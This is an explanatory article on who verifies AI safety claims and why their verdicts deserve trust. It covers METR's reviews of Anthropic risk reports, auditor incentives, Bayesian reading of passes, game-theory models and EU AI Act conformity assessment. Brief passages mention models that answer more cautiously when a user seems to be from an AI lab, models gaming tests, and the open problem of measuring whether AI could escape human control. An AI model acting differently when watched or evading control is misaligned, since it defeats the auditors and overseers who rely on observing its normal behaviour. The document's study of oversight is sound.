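# Trust in the bodies that verify AI safety, and how AI systems are audited

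## Who verifies AI systems, and what it means to trust them

Verifying an artificial intelligence (AI) system means checking whether claims about it are true, such as that a chatbot will refuse to help with a weapon or that a hiring tool treats applicants lawfully. Companies do much of this checking themselves. Outside organisations do a growing share, and governments, business customers and the public increasingly act on what those organisations report. A verification body is any organisation that checks claims about an AI system or its developer and reports a conclusion that others rely on.

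Most people who rely on a body that verifies AI systems cannot repeat its work. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that publishing more safety information would only partly help, because companies have legitimate reasons to keep many details confidential and interpreting the details takes expertise. Several of the 48 authors work for organisations that do this kind of verification, so they may benefit from the additional auditing they recommend.

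In August 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, published a Risk Report. In one section, the company judged the risk of catastrophe from AI systems automating research and development (R&D) to be low. METR, a Californian nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI systems, examined the section with access to a private version of the report and other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was low but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early warning threshold.

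METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a longer study published the same day, disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said its aim was to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. The public and private versions of Anthropic's own report also differed slightly. According to the commentator Markus Brinsa in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet made its research twice as fast, but said in the private version that it might have.

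So readers have a company's conclusion that the risk was low, an outside assessment from METR that largely agrees, and little of the evidence behind either. For nearly everyone, whether to believe that conclusion depends on how trustworthy METR is.

### The vocabulary of checking

Most of the terms predate AI and come from product testing and international trade. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), an international standard, defines them. The *first party* makes or supplies the thing being examined. The *second party* buys or uses it. A *third party* is independent of both. In the case above, Anthropic is the first party and METR is the third. A bank that tried out Claude before signing a contract would be the second.

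An *evaluation* is a test of what an AI system does or can do. An *audit* is a structured examination of a system or an organisation against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion. A test can produce a good measurement before anyone has decided what score is acceptable, but an audit needs that decision first. People in the AI industry often use the two words loosely, and some "audits" are evaluations.

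*Conformity assessment* is the general name for procedures that show whether a product, system or organisation meets specified requirements. According to BSI, the British standards body, it includes testing, inspection, certification and accreditation. *Certification* is a third party's written statement that the requirements are met. *Accreditation* is a higher authority's formal recognition that a verifier is competent and impartial.

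One of Anthropic's certificates shows how standards, audits and accreditation build on one another. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work. Schellman, an American audit firm, checked Anthropic against the standard and issued a certificate, which Anthropic announced in January 2025. The ANSI National Accreditation Board accredits Schellman, oversees it and can withdraw its accreditation. The certificate covers Anthropic's management system and does not establish that any particular Claude model is safe.

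METR's reviews are backed by much less standard-setting and oversight. In September 2026, the science journalist Jacek Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard existed for what a rigorous audit of a leading AI company involves. No body accredits the evaluators either. Brundage and colleagues want governments to create one, an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the board that oversees the accountants of American public companies.

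### Five kinds of verification body

Verification bodies differ most in three practical respects: where their money comes from, what they can look at, and what happens if they object.

| Kind of body | Example | Who pays | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | EU AI Office | Taxpayers | Documents and models that the law lets it demand | Supply of a general-purpose model in the EU; it can also seek fines |
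| Government testing institute | UK AI Security Institute | Taxpayers | What developers agree to show | Nothing directly |
| Notified body | TÜV SÜD | The manufacturer | Technical files, test results, the product | The certificate, and so legal sale where the law requires one |
| Certification or accounting firm | Schellman | The company under examination | Records, systems and staff within an agreed scope | Its own certificate or report |
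| Non-profit evaluator | METR | Donors | What developers agree to show | Nothing directly |

Regulators are the rarest of these in AI. A speaker on Lawfare, a publication about law and national security, counted ten AI safety institutes and similar government offices worldwide. Only the EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, was a regulator. The rest were scientific offices, which advance the science of AI safety for a government but cannot issue orders.

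Despite their lack of power, the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed, according to Brundage and colleagues. But this depends on developers giving testers access and choosing to act on the findings. Governments also struggle to hire and keep enough specialists. The EU AI Office pays METR for technical help in assessing the risk that people lose control of AI systems, and the UK institute is among METR's funders. The opinions of a government office and a nonprofit may therefore not be independent, because some of the same people may have contributed to both.

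Notified bodies are organisations that EU member states designate to carry out third-party checks under EU law. TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, has long held that role for medical devices. The arrangement is odd because a private firm exercises something close to public authority over the manufacturers that pay it.

Certification and accounting firms also operate commercially, but without the legal authority. Consultancies have joined them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names Accenture as one of the company's evaluators. Accountants have long experience of examining clients' confidential records and reporting on them to outsiders. But Brundage and colleagues cite the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as a warning of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients.

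Non-profit evaluators try to avoid that problem by raising money elsewhere. METR relies mainly on donations, takes no funding from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of the leading developers. It does accept large amounts of free model use from those companies, which it needs for its tests. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI said it offers all its outside assessors compensation, which some decline, and promised that no payment would depend on the result. OpenAI also kept the right to review and approve what assessors publish about their work.

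A single evaluator's access can vary greatly from one job to the next. When METR (2026) assessed the model Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it had ten business days of access, benchmark scores and questionnaire answers from Anthropic, and an interview with one staff member. Anthropic could edit the text. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, used only the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. The review covered the risk of AI systems acting against their makers' intentions, which Anthropic had just raised from a rating of "very low" to "low" (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). For the R&D study in November, METR had internal data on training and computing power, the company's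 forecasts, and interviews with relevant staff.

One organisation issued those three verdicts in a little over two months, and they do not deserve equal weight. The newest arrangements give evaluators more access. Anthropic, which had signed a White House accord pledging to work with outside evaluators, announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive access like an employee's.

The power to block a model may also matter less than it seems if it comes late. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, argues in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that public release is no longer the important barrier to harm. Some evaluators therefore want outside testing while a model is still in training. A body that could block only the sale of a finished model could not prevent its use inside the company that built it.

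### Trust and trustworthiness

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), by the management scholars Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman, gives the most widely used definition of trust. It defines trusting someone as being willing to be vulnerable to what they do, expecting them to do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control them. This definition fits readers of a redacted safety review, who have to rely on the reviewers without seeing the full review.

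*Trustworthiness* is the competence, honesty and reliability that would justify trust, whether or not anyone trusts. Either trust or trustworthiness can exist without the other. Investors relied on Enron's audited accounts until the company failed. In 2008, a producer in China sold baby formula contaminated with melamine, and thousands of babies went to hospital. Brundage and colleagues regard later government recalls of milk as a sign of a working safety system, but many Chinese consumers still distrust domestic milk and seek out foreign milk.

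The goal, then, should be *calibrated trust*, which rises and falls with actual trustworthiness. More trust is not always better, because when a verification body issues a *false pass* (a favourable verdict on a system that does not meet the requirement), the damage grows with the number of people who believe it. Too little trust is also harmful, because even a careful check can't protect people if everyone ignores it.

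Trust can also be badly calibrated when the verifier has done nothing wrong. Financial auditors call this the *expectations gap*. The public tends to think an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, but auditors have a more limited mandate. The same confusion could easily arise with AI. For example, someone might read Schellman's certificate for a company's management system as proof that the company's chatbot is harmless, which Schellman never claimed.

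### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman also asked why people find one party more trustworthy than another, and settled on ability, benevolence and integrity. An auditor may be strong on two of these and fail on the third. Because all three are perceptions, the model explains why someone trusts an auditor, even if that person's judgment is wrong.

Ability means skill within a particular domain. An excellent accountant may not know how a language model can game a test. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko that he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks an audit team needs expertise matching each role on the development team. Lack of money also limits ability. One tester told Axios that to check properly whether a model can exploit unpublished software flaws, his team would have to buy knowledge of such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding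 against the Russian and North Korean governments.

Auditors need to know some things that nobody knows yet. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, kept a model's task the same but varied the apparent identity of the person it was talking to. Models tended to answer more cautiously when that person seemed to work at an AI lab. The effects were small on average, but they are a problem for auditors, who need to observe normal behaviour. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. If she is right, it is premature to talk of "verifying" safety on this point, and even the best auditor can offer only an informed judgment.

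Benevolence means wanting the trusting party to do well, for reasons other than profit. The model describes two parties and needs some adjustment for audits, which involve at least three: the auditor, the company under examination, and the outsider who relies on the result. Benevolence towards the company does not reassure the outsider. Lilian Edwards, a professor emerita of law, told Krywko that seating auditors among a developer's staff is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." METR's refusal of company money is some evidence that it is on the outsider's side, but it is not conclusive, because evaluators still need the companies' goodwill to get access.

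Integrity means keeping to principles that the trusting party accepts. For an auditor, these would include applying the same criteria to every client, disclosing conflicts of interest and reporting unwelcome findings. Outsiders can sometimes observe integrity, for example when a reviewer reports faults that it could have left out to please the developer. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and accepted its conclusion that the risk from automated R&D was very low, but said the report's evidence was inadequate to establish it. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

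### The public and the institutions

Public trust is the trust of citizens and ordinary users. Few of them will ever read an audit report. Most rely on a label, a headline, or a general feeling about companies and governments.

*Institutional trust*, the trust of governments, business buyers and insurers, works differently because institutions can bargain. A large customer can make an audit a condition of the contract, and a regulator may be able to demand the full text. After METR's November study, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, urged the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic, which no private reader can do, and read what the public could not.

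Institutions may also rely on an audit that they do not much believe. Brundage and colleagues note that an audit can help a business show, if something later goes wrong, that it took reasonable care when it adopted an AI system. A business has good reason to want an audit for this purpose, so wanting one is only weak evidence that it trusts the findings. Insurers have a financial stake in whether audits are reliable. Some already exclude harms from AI, and Brundage and colleagues expect reliable audits to give insurers the data they need to price these risks.

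Measuring trust in an auditor takes different evidence from judging whether the auditor is trustworthy. Surveys record whom people say they trust, and experiments show whether a label or certificate changes what people believe or choose, but neither can establish that the body behind the label deserved their trust. Theory can show when an auditor's incentives make its reports credible, and written rules and procedures set out what the auditor is supposed to do. The best evidence of what auditors actually do comes from field studies in older industries, where researchers could compare auditors' reports with the facts, and from the records of the few laws that have required AI audits. Recent disputes over evaluators' independence show particular bodies under pressure, but they are a poor guide to how often things go wrong, because successes seldom make the news.

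## Theory: when an auditor's word deserves belief

Buyers need auditors most when they cannot judge quality for themselves. They can judge many products by using them, but using an AI system often doesn't reveal whether it is safe.

Economists sort goods by when the buyer learns their quality. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives the examples of clothes, which a shopper can inspect before paying, and wine, which the shopper has to drink to judge. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term *credence good* for something whose quality the buyer may never learn. For example, a driver whose car runs well after a repair still doesn't know whether it needed the new part.

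A hospital could likewise use an AI system to read scans for years without learning how many tumours the system had missed. Rare failures are even harder to notice. A system that fails dangerously once in every 10,000 uses has about a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 uses without a failure, so a customer's good experience is weak evidence that the system is safe.

Some sellers of credence goods exploit what their customers can't see. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, describe an experiment in which a patient who needed no dental work visited 180 Swiss dentists, and 50 recommended treatment. Competition doesn't necessarily prevent this. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, modelled a competitive market in which customers cannot assess the service before or after buying it, and found no equilibrium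 free of fraud.

According to Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, liability and verifiability can work as remedies, though only under fairly strict conditions. Liability stops the seller from supplying less than the customer needs, and verifiability lets the customer check which service the seller provided. Buyers of AI systems often have neither, because harm can be hard to trace to a particular model and few buyers have the skill or access to examine one.

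Certification is a third remedy. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, explain that a certifier may have expertise that buyers lack, can pool many customers' experience, and reports results in a form that lets buyers compare sellers. Good sellers also have a reason to want certification. In 1894 an association of American fire insurers founded the bureau that became Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical devices for a fee. This let makers of safe devices set themselves apart from makers of dangerous ones.

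But an audit is a credence good too. Someone who reads a favourable report usually can't tell whether the auditor worked carefully, so they have to trust the auditor instead of the party being audited. Creane, Jeitschko and Sim found that certification can even leave society worse off when it is costly or imperfect.

### What a reader can conclude from a pass

The value of a pass depends on how often unsafe systems also get one. Suppose that a share *p* of AI systems is safe, meaning that they meet the requirement the auditor tests. The auditor passes a share *s* of the safe systems and a share *f* of the unsafe ones, so *f* is the false-pass rate. Of all systems, a share *ps* is safe and passes, and a share (1 − *p*)*f* is unsafe and passes. The chance that a passed system is safe is the number of safe passes divided by the number of all passes:

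P(safe given pass) = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

This is a case of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The table applies it to 1,000 systems, of which 700 are safe (*p* = 0.7). The auditors pass 95% of the safe ones (*s* = 0.95).

| False-pass rate | Safe systems that pass | Unsafe systems that pass | Chance that a passed system is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
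| 0.1 | 665 | 30 | 96% |
| 0.6 | 665 | 180 | 79% |
| 0.95 | 665 | 285 | 70% |

Before the audit, a reader should have thought the system 70% likely to be safe. A pass from the strictest auditor raises that to 96%. If the auditor passes 60% of unsafe systems, a pass raises it only to 79%. If the auditor passes 95% of unsafe systems, the same rate as for safe ones, the reader learns nothing from a pass.

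All three auditors treat safe developers identically, so those developers can't warn anyone about the lenient auditors from their own experience. Readers can't easily tell strict auditors from lenient ones either. Suppose a reader thinks an auditor is equally likely to have a false-pass rate of 0.1 or 0.6. After a pass, the reader should be about 86% confident that the developer is safe, which is too low if the auditor is strict and too high if it is lenient. The reader trusts a pass from either kind of auditor equally, so the strict one gets no credit for its extra work.

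The share of systems that are safe before the audit also matters. If only 20% were safe, a pass from an auditor with a false-pass rate of 0.1 would mean a 70% chance of safety. So an auditor that attracts unusually risky clients needs to be stricter than its rivals for its passes to deserve the same belief. Measuring the false-pass rate is difficult because someone has to know independently whether a system is safe, for example by planting a fault in it and seeing whether the auditor finds it.

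### Reputation, and who pays

The usual argument for believing an auditor is that lying would ruin its business. An auditor that cares only about money will stay honest if

chance of exposure × future business lost > gain from leniency

A hypothetical auditor has 20 clients, each worth $500,000 in future profit. One client's system fails the tests, and the client will leave if the auditor reports it. A false pass therefore gains the auditor $500,000, but if anyone exposes it, all 20 clients leave and the auditor loses $10 million. The expected loss is $1 million if the chance of exposure is 10%, and $200,000 if it is 2%. On average, the auditor profits from a false pass only when the chance of exposure is below 5%.

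This fails most obviously when exposure is rare. Many unsafe systems never cause a visible accident, and when one does, the auditor can say that nobody could have foreseen it. *The Value of Delegated Quality Control* (Saak, 2016) models an inspection that yields hard evidence only when quality is bad, so an auditor who hides the evidence looks just like one who found nothing wrong. Redaction can make exposure rarer still, since outsiders cannot compare a verdict with evidence they haven't seen.

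An auditor with fewer clients needs a higher chance of exposure to stay honest. In the example, the break-even chance is one divided by the number of clients, so an auditor with two clients stays honest only if exposure is at least 50% likely. Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, so specialist evaluators are close to the two-client case.

When clients choose and pay their auditor, the auditor may also lose more than one client by giving an honest verdict. If three others hear that it is strict and leave, the gain from leniency rises to $2 million and the break-even point to 20%. Exposure may then do a lenient auditor less harm, because developers that merely need a certificate might seek it out, even though those that want a rigorous verdict will avoid it. The reputation argument therefore depends on readers who reject weak certificates. Even a long-established reputation may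 not be enough. Bond ratings date from 1909, yet Dranove and Jin note that many people blamed the rating agencies for declaring firms sound before the financial crisis.

An evaluator funded by donations, such as METR, has no fee from the developer to protect, but leniency still helps it keep access to the developer's models and data. An evaluator that cares about its mission may want that access even more than an accountant wants a fee.

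Two remedies follow from the inequality. Someone other than the client can choose and pay the auditor, which reduces the gain from leniency. A second inspector can also recheck a random sample of audits, which raises the chance of exposure. A field trial with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat used both.

### Users, developers and regulators in one model

The reputation argument treats readers' behaviour as fixed. In *Trust AI Regulation?*, Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024) let it change, using evolutionary game theory, in which players copy the strategies of others who are doing better. Their model has users, developers and regulators, and they count private audit firms with their own profit motives among the possible regulators. The table gives the payoffs with the numbers from their main simulations.

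| Player | Choice | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| User | Adopt the AI system or not | 4 if it is safe; less, or a loss, if it is unsafe; 0 without adoption |
| Developer | Build safely or not | 4 if users adopt, minus 0.5 for building safely, or minus 1.5 if an effective regulator punishes unsafe work |
| Regulator | Regulate effectively or not | 4 if users adopt, minus the cost of regulating effectively (0.5 or 5), minus 0.5 for punishing a developer |

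In the basic version, the regulator earns 4 from adoption whether or not it does its job, so it always does better by shirking. Harsher punishment for developers changes nothing, because no regulator imposes it. Alalawi and colleagues then gave regulators a bonus for each unsafe developer they caught. This helped in some conditions, but it could also produce a cycle. Once most developers were developing safely, regulators had few bonuses to earn and stopped checking, and unsafe development came back.

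In the version with conditional trust, users adopt AI only if the regulator has a good reputation, so a regulator that shirks loses its payoff of 4. If everyone else cooperates and effective regulation costs 0.5, doing the job properly leaves the regulator 3.5 better off than shirking, and the simulations reached widespread trust, effective regulation and safe development. If it costs 5, the regulator is 1 worse off and the arrangement fails. At that cost, conditional trust reduced adoption where even unsafe AI gave users some benefit, because users were waiting for a regulator that had no reason to act.

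This result is less reassuring than it looks because the model assumes that everyone knows the regulator's reputation, that the reputation is accurate, and that learning it takes no effort. With a credence good, establishing an accurate and widely known reputation is the hardest part. The model also assumes that an effective regulator catches every unsafe developer and that the regulator's income depends on adoption. Donors fund METR regardless of how many people use Claude, so public distrust wouldn't discipline METR in the way the model describes.

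In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that information is free and define trust as checking less often. In their model, some users always check, some never check, and some check every time until they have seen three safe rounds, then check only a quarter of the time. They find three stable outcomes: unsafe AI that nobody adopts, unsafe AI that many people adopt, and safe AI that many people adopt. The safe outcome is stable only if the penalty for unsafe work exceeds the extra cost of safety.

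The outcome depends heavily on the cost of checking. In one set of simulations, where the penalty was only a fifth of the cost of safety, developers still became fully cooperative when the cost of checking was low. At a moderate cost, they alternated between safe and unsafe work. At a high cost, users stopped checking, developers exploited them, and adoption collapsed. So a minority of vigilant users can protect everyone else, but each user is tempted to leave the checking to others.

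Journalists and other commentators might do the checking instead. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) adds them as a fourth player that can pay to investigate either developers or regulators, and that gains reputation from correct recommendations. In this model, if commentators report accurately on developers, users no longer need the regulator, which then gains nothing from working. If commentators report on the regulator, it loses users' trust if it shirks. This second arrangement preserves the incentive to regulate, but users still depend on commentators being willing to pay for real investigation.

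*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) put large language models in the players' roles and found that conditional trust could make outcomes worse. This is a weak reason for caution about the earlier result, because a language model's choice in a one-page game is a poor guide to how a regulator behaves. The studies that support conditional trust aren't independent of one another, since The Anh Han of Teesside University is an author of all three. None of them fits its model to data on real regulators.

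### Is more trust the right aim?

The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in *What makes a Good Auditor?* (2009), thinks much of the public debate about trust starts from the wrong question. An institution cannot produce trust directly, because other people give or withhold it. Trust is also valuable to those who give it only if it is well placed. In a TEDx talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill says, "More trust is not an intelligent aim in this life." Investors who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, for example, trusted him too much.

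People can't learn from polls whom to trust. O'Neill cites a 2007 poll in which 90% of British respondents trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% trusted journalists. A patient deciding whether to believe a particular doctor about a particular treatment learns little from strangers' attitudes.

O'Neill thinks audits and other systems of accountability are meant to give institutions a reason to behave well and to help outsiders judge whether they do. A system can achieve the first and fail at the second. Medical consent forms are her best example. Doctors must give patients long, technical documents, which patients sign without understanding. As a result, a trustworthy doctor may end up less trusted than one who offered a short, honest explanation. Over the two or three decades before her lecture, Britain demanded more and more accountability from its institutions, while polls generally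 showed falling trust in them.

That last observation is weaker than the rest of her case. Falling trust may have caused the demand for accountability, and scandals could have caused both. One could also reply that most people needn't understand an audit if specialists read it for them. O'Neill partly anticipates this when she rejects giving professionals serious audits and everyone else public relations. Her objection is strong against publishing a technical safety report and calling it transparency, but weaker against publishing simple facts that an ordinary reader can use, such as who paid the auditor, who could edit the report, and how many systems the auditor has failed.

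The accounting scholar Michael Power took a more pessimistic view in his 1994 paper *The Audit Society*, which argued that auditing can spread whether or not it works. *There is no such thing as an audit society* (Maltby, 2007) sets out his argument in order to attack it. In Power's account, auditors come to examine an organisation's system for monitoring itself instead of its work, and the organisation rearranges itself to be easy to audit. Outsiders never clearly learn whether an audit succeeded, so failures don't discredit the practice, which has become a ritual that makes people less anxious. The expectations gap even benefits auditors, who charge fees to match the public's high expectations, and regulators, who appear to be in control.

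Power's argument is harder to answer than a complaint about fees because it doesn't depend on anyone being corrupt. Everyone involved in an audit can be sincere, and the reader of the report can still learn nothing. Certificates that cover only a company's management system are an obvious candidate for this problem.

Maltby replies that Power never defines audit, so his claims cover very different activities, and that he leaves out the people who would benefit if audits worked. Electrical standards do distinguish products that electrocute their users from safe ones. In 1997 an Ernst & Young audit paid for by Nike disclosed lethal dangers to the company's workers in Vietnam. Power's *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024) discusses the criticism that his work tended to "sample on the dependent variable", which means choosing cases because they show the effect. It is therefore best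 to assume that an audit can become a ritual and that a researcher could detect when this happens. METR publicly faulted Anthropic's evidence, which would have been unlikely in a pure ritual.

The EU's AI Act, its main law on AI, raises a different problem, which is what passing an audit shows. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, argue that the EU treated an AI system as trustworthy if its risks are acceptable, and that it adopted a "simplistic conceptualization of trust". For example, a system that detects benefit fraud might wrongly accuse one honest claimant in a hundred. An official might find that rate acceptable given the money saved. Passing an audit against the official's threshold would show that the system meets that standard, but a claimant could accept every figure in the assessment and still have good reason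 not to trust the system or the agency using it.

In an earlier version of the paper, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2022) warned that citizens' actual trust might not match the trustworthiness of the AI that governments use. According to The Regulatory Review's *Is the Artificial Intelligence Act Trustworthy?* (2023), they recommend a more participatory approach. That approach would at least give the people who bear a risk some say in whether it is acceptable.

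The EU has a reasonable defence, because an auditor can test a system against a risk threshold but not whether it deserves trust in some fuller sense. *Keep Trusting* notes that there is still no consensus on what makes an AI system trustworthy. *Beyond trustworthy AI* points out that the Act sets no explicit policy goal for human trust, so the Act may promise less than its critics suppose. But the objection still applies to anyone who presents a certificate of legal conformity as a reason for citizens to trust a system, because "safe" in the Bayes formula can only mean whatever the auditor tested for.

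### Predictions

Some of these arguments can be tested against evidence. If being paid by clients makes auditors lenient, changing who chooses and pays them should change what they report about similar clients. If it doesn't, the problem is more likely to be auditors' skill or access. If Power's account is right, inspectors who recheck audited sites will find little connection between the auditors' verdicts and actual conditions.

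The model of conditional trust works only if users can distinguish a strong verifier from a weak one. Experiments can test whether they do by varying who backs a certification label. If any official-looking seal raises trust by the same amount, lenient auditors are at little risk of losing public trust. O'Neill's argument suggests that better information should make people more selective, raising trust in some bodies and lowering it in others. A survey that reports only average trust could miss this effect.

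Bashir and colleagues' work suggests that many companies will ignore a law requiring AI audits if the expected penalty is smaller than the cost of complying and outsiders cannot easily check who has complied. And if people read more carefully when they stand to lose something, insurers who would have to pay if an audit wrongly passed a system are likely to ask harder questions about the audit than companies that only need a certificate for their files.

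## How conformity assessment works under the EU AI Act and international standards

The EU AI Act requires a company to complete a conformity assessment before it sells a high-risk AI system in the EU. In most of the areas that the Act lists, the company assesses its own system, without an outside inspector.

None of this is compulsory yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law published in the Official Journal of the European Union in July 2026 as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), postponed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were late. Systems for high-risk uses such as hiring must comply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. The rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028, a year late. The Act will take full effect only then, according to the European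 Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. For now, we can assess who must check what under the written procedure, but not how well they will do it.

### The procedure, step by step

The *provider*, the company that develops an AI system and sells it under its own name, first determines whether the system is high-risk. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product already covered by strict EU safety law, as with software that keeps a surgical robot from injuring the patient. It can also qualify because its purpose falls within one of the eight areas in the Act's Annex III: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

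A provider in one of those areas can still avoid most of the rules if it concludes that its system poses no significant risk. It must document its reasoning, show it to authorities on request, and register the system in an EU database. Until July 2026, the Act also required the provider to include a short summary of that reasoning in the database. The Omnibus deleted this requirement, so outsiders will see which exemption a provider used but not why it thought the exemption applied.

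High-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, training data, record-keeping, instructions, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The amended wording, which the law firm Osborne Clarke set out in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), leaves much for the provider to decide. The provider must test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", and any remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but the Act gives no figures for either. The provider also needs a *quality management system*, a set of written procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products.

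The provider records all this in the technical documentation, which covers the system's purpose and design, the origin and labelling of the training data, the trade-offs the developers made, accuracy for particular groups of people, and signed and dated test reports. Authorities can request the documentation for ten years after the system goes on sale. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept.

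The assessment follows one of two routes. Annex VI of the Act sets out the shorter one, *internal control*, in four brief points. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines its own technical documentation, and verifies that the way it develops and monitors the system matches that documentation. The provider does all of this alone, and Annex VI does not require a written report.

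The other route uses a notified body, which follows the procedure in the Act's *Annex VII*. The body examines the provider's quality management system and then the documentation for each AI system. It can have full access to the training and test data where it needs them. It can demand more tests, and must run its own if the provider's tests don't satisfy it. It can access the model's internal parameters only after all other reasonable means have failed. The body then issues a certificate or gives reasons for refusing one. If it refuses because of the training data, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again. The body also carries out periodic audits.

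Notified bodies have stronger rights than METR had when it assessed Claude Mythos 5.1, because METR depended on what Anthropic agreed to provide. A notified body can withhold the certificate if it cannot get the evidence it needs.

The route depends on the area, as the European Commission's *Article 43* sets out. For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, providers use internal control, without a notified body. For the eighth, biometrics, providers can choose either route if they have fully applied harmonised standards, and otherwise must use a notified body. So once the standards exist, a company could lawfully sell any kind of system in Annex III without an outside verifier. The Commission can extend notified-body checks to the other seven areas, but it must first consider how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

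AI in regulated products goes through the assessment procedure in the relevant product law, with the AI Act's requirements added. This procedure often involves a notified body. The Omnibus clarifies that if the product law lets a manufacturer rely on harmonised standards instead, the manufacturer doesn't have to use a notified body merely because its product contains high-risk AI.

After the assessment, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, which states that the system meets the requirements and that the provider alone is responsible for the declaration. The provider then adds the CE mark, which also appears on products such as toys and kettles. Software carries a digital version. If a notified body carried out the assessment, its identification number follows the mark, so a CE mark without a number on a CV-screening tool means that the provider assessed the tool itself. Providers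 of most Annex III systems must also register them in the EU database before selling them.

The provider's duties continue after the sale. It must collect data on how the system performs, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, report serious incidents, and correct or withdraw a system that no longer complies. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. A notified body decides whether a change to a system it certified needs a new assessment, while under internal control the provider decides this itself.

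A provider that lawfully sells one copy of a system before the rules start can keep selling the same model without any assessment until it significantly changes the design. A hiring tool first sold in November 2027 could therefore stay on the market for years unassessed. Most software changes often, which should limit the effect of this exemption, but it also gives companies a reason to describe their changes as minor. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

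### Two examples

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. *AI Act*, the European Commission's overview of the law, lists CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use. The company cannot claim the exemption for tools that pose no significant risk, because systems that profile individuals do not qualify for it under the Act.

The company has to look for bias and reduce it, but it chooses the measure and the threshold. Suppose 500 men and 500 women with similar qualifications apply in its test, and the tool shortlists 100 of the men and 75 of the women. The women's success rate is 75% of the men's. The tool would pass if the company had set a minimum of 70%, but would need improvement if it had set 80%. The company could complete every step of internal control with either threshold. An authority might later reject the lower one, and discrimination law also applies,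 but nobody outside the company has to look at the figure before the tool goes on sale.

If the company built its tool on a general-purpose model such as Claude, it would still be the provider of the tool, and the model's developer would have to agree in writing what information and technical access to supply. Separate obligations, with their own code of practice, apply to the model, which doesn't go through this procedure. An employer that adapts a general chatbot to rank applicants can also become a provider, perhaps without realising it. If the chatbot's maker had clearly ruled out high-risk uses, it doesn't have to help the employer.

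Another company might sell a system that identifies banned spectators in footage from a stadium's cameras. This is remote biometric identification, so the company can use internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards. Otherwise, it applies to a notified body of its choice, submits its documentation, and declares that it hasn't made the same application to any other notified body.

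The notified body could find problems that don't show up in a headline accuracy figure. If 10 of 50,000 spectators are banned, a system that recognises nine of them and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the others will produce about 59 alerts, of which around 50 (85%) will be false. The Act deals with this by requiring at least two competent people to confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it, though it allows exceptions for police and border control. The notified body would have to check that the system is designed to work this way.

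If the customer were a police force, a public market surveillance authority would do the notified body's job. If the company built the system on its own general-purpose model, or if the system is part of a very large online platform, the Omnibus makes the Commission responsible for any third-party assessment. The Commission entrusts the work to a notified body, which acts on its behalf, while the provider pays the body directly. This separates choosing the auditor from paying it, which is half of the remedy that the reputation argument suggests, but it will apply to few systems.

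### How a notified body gets and keeps its status

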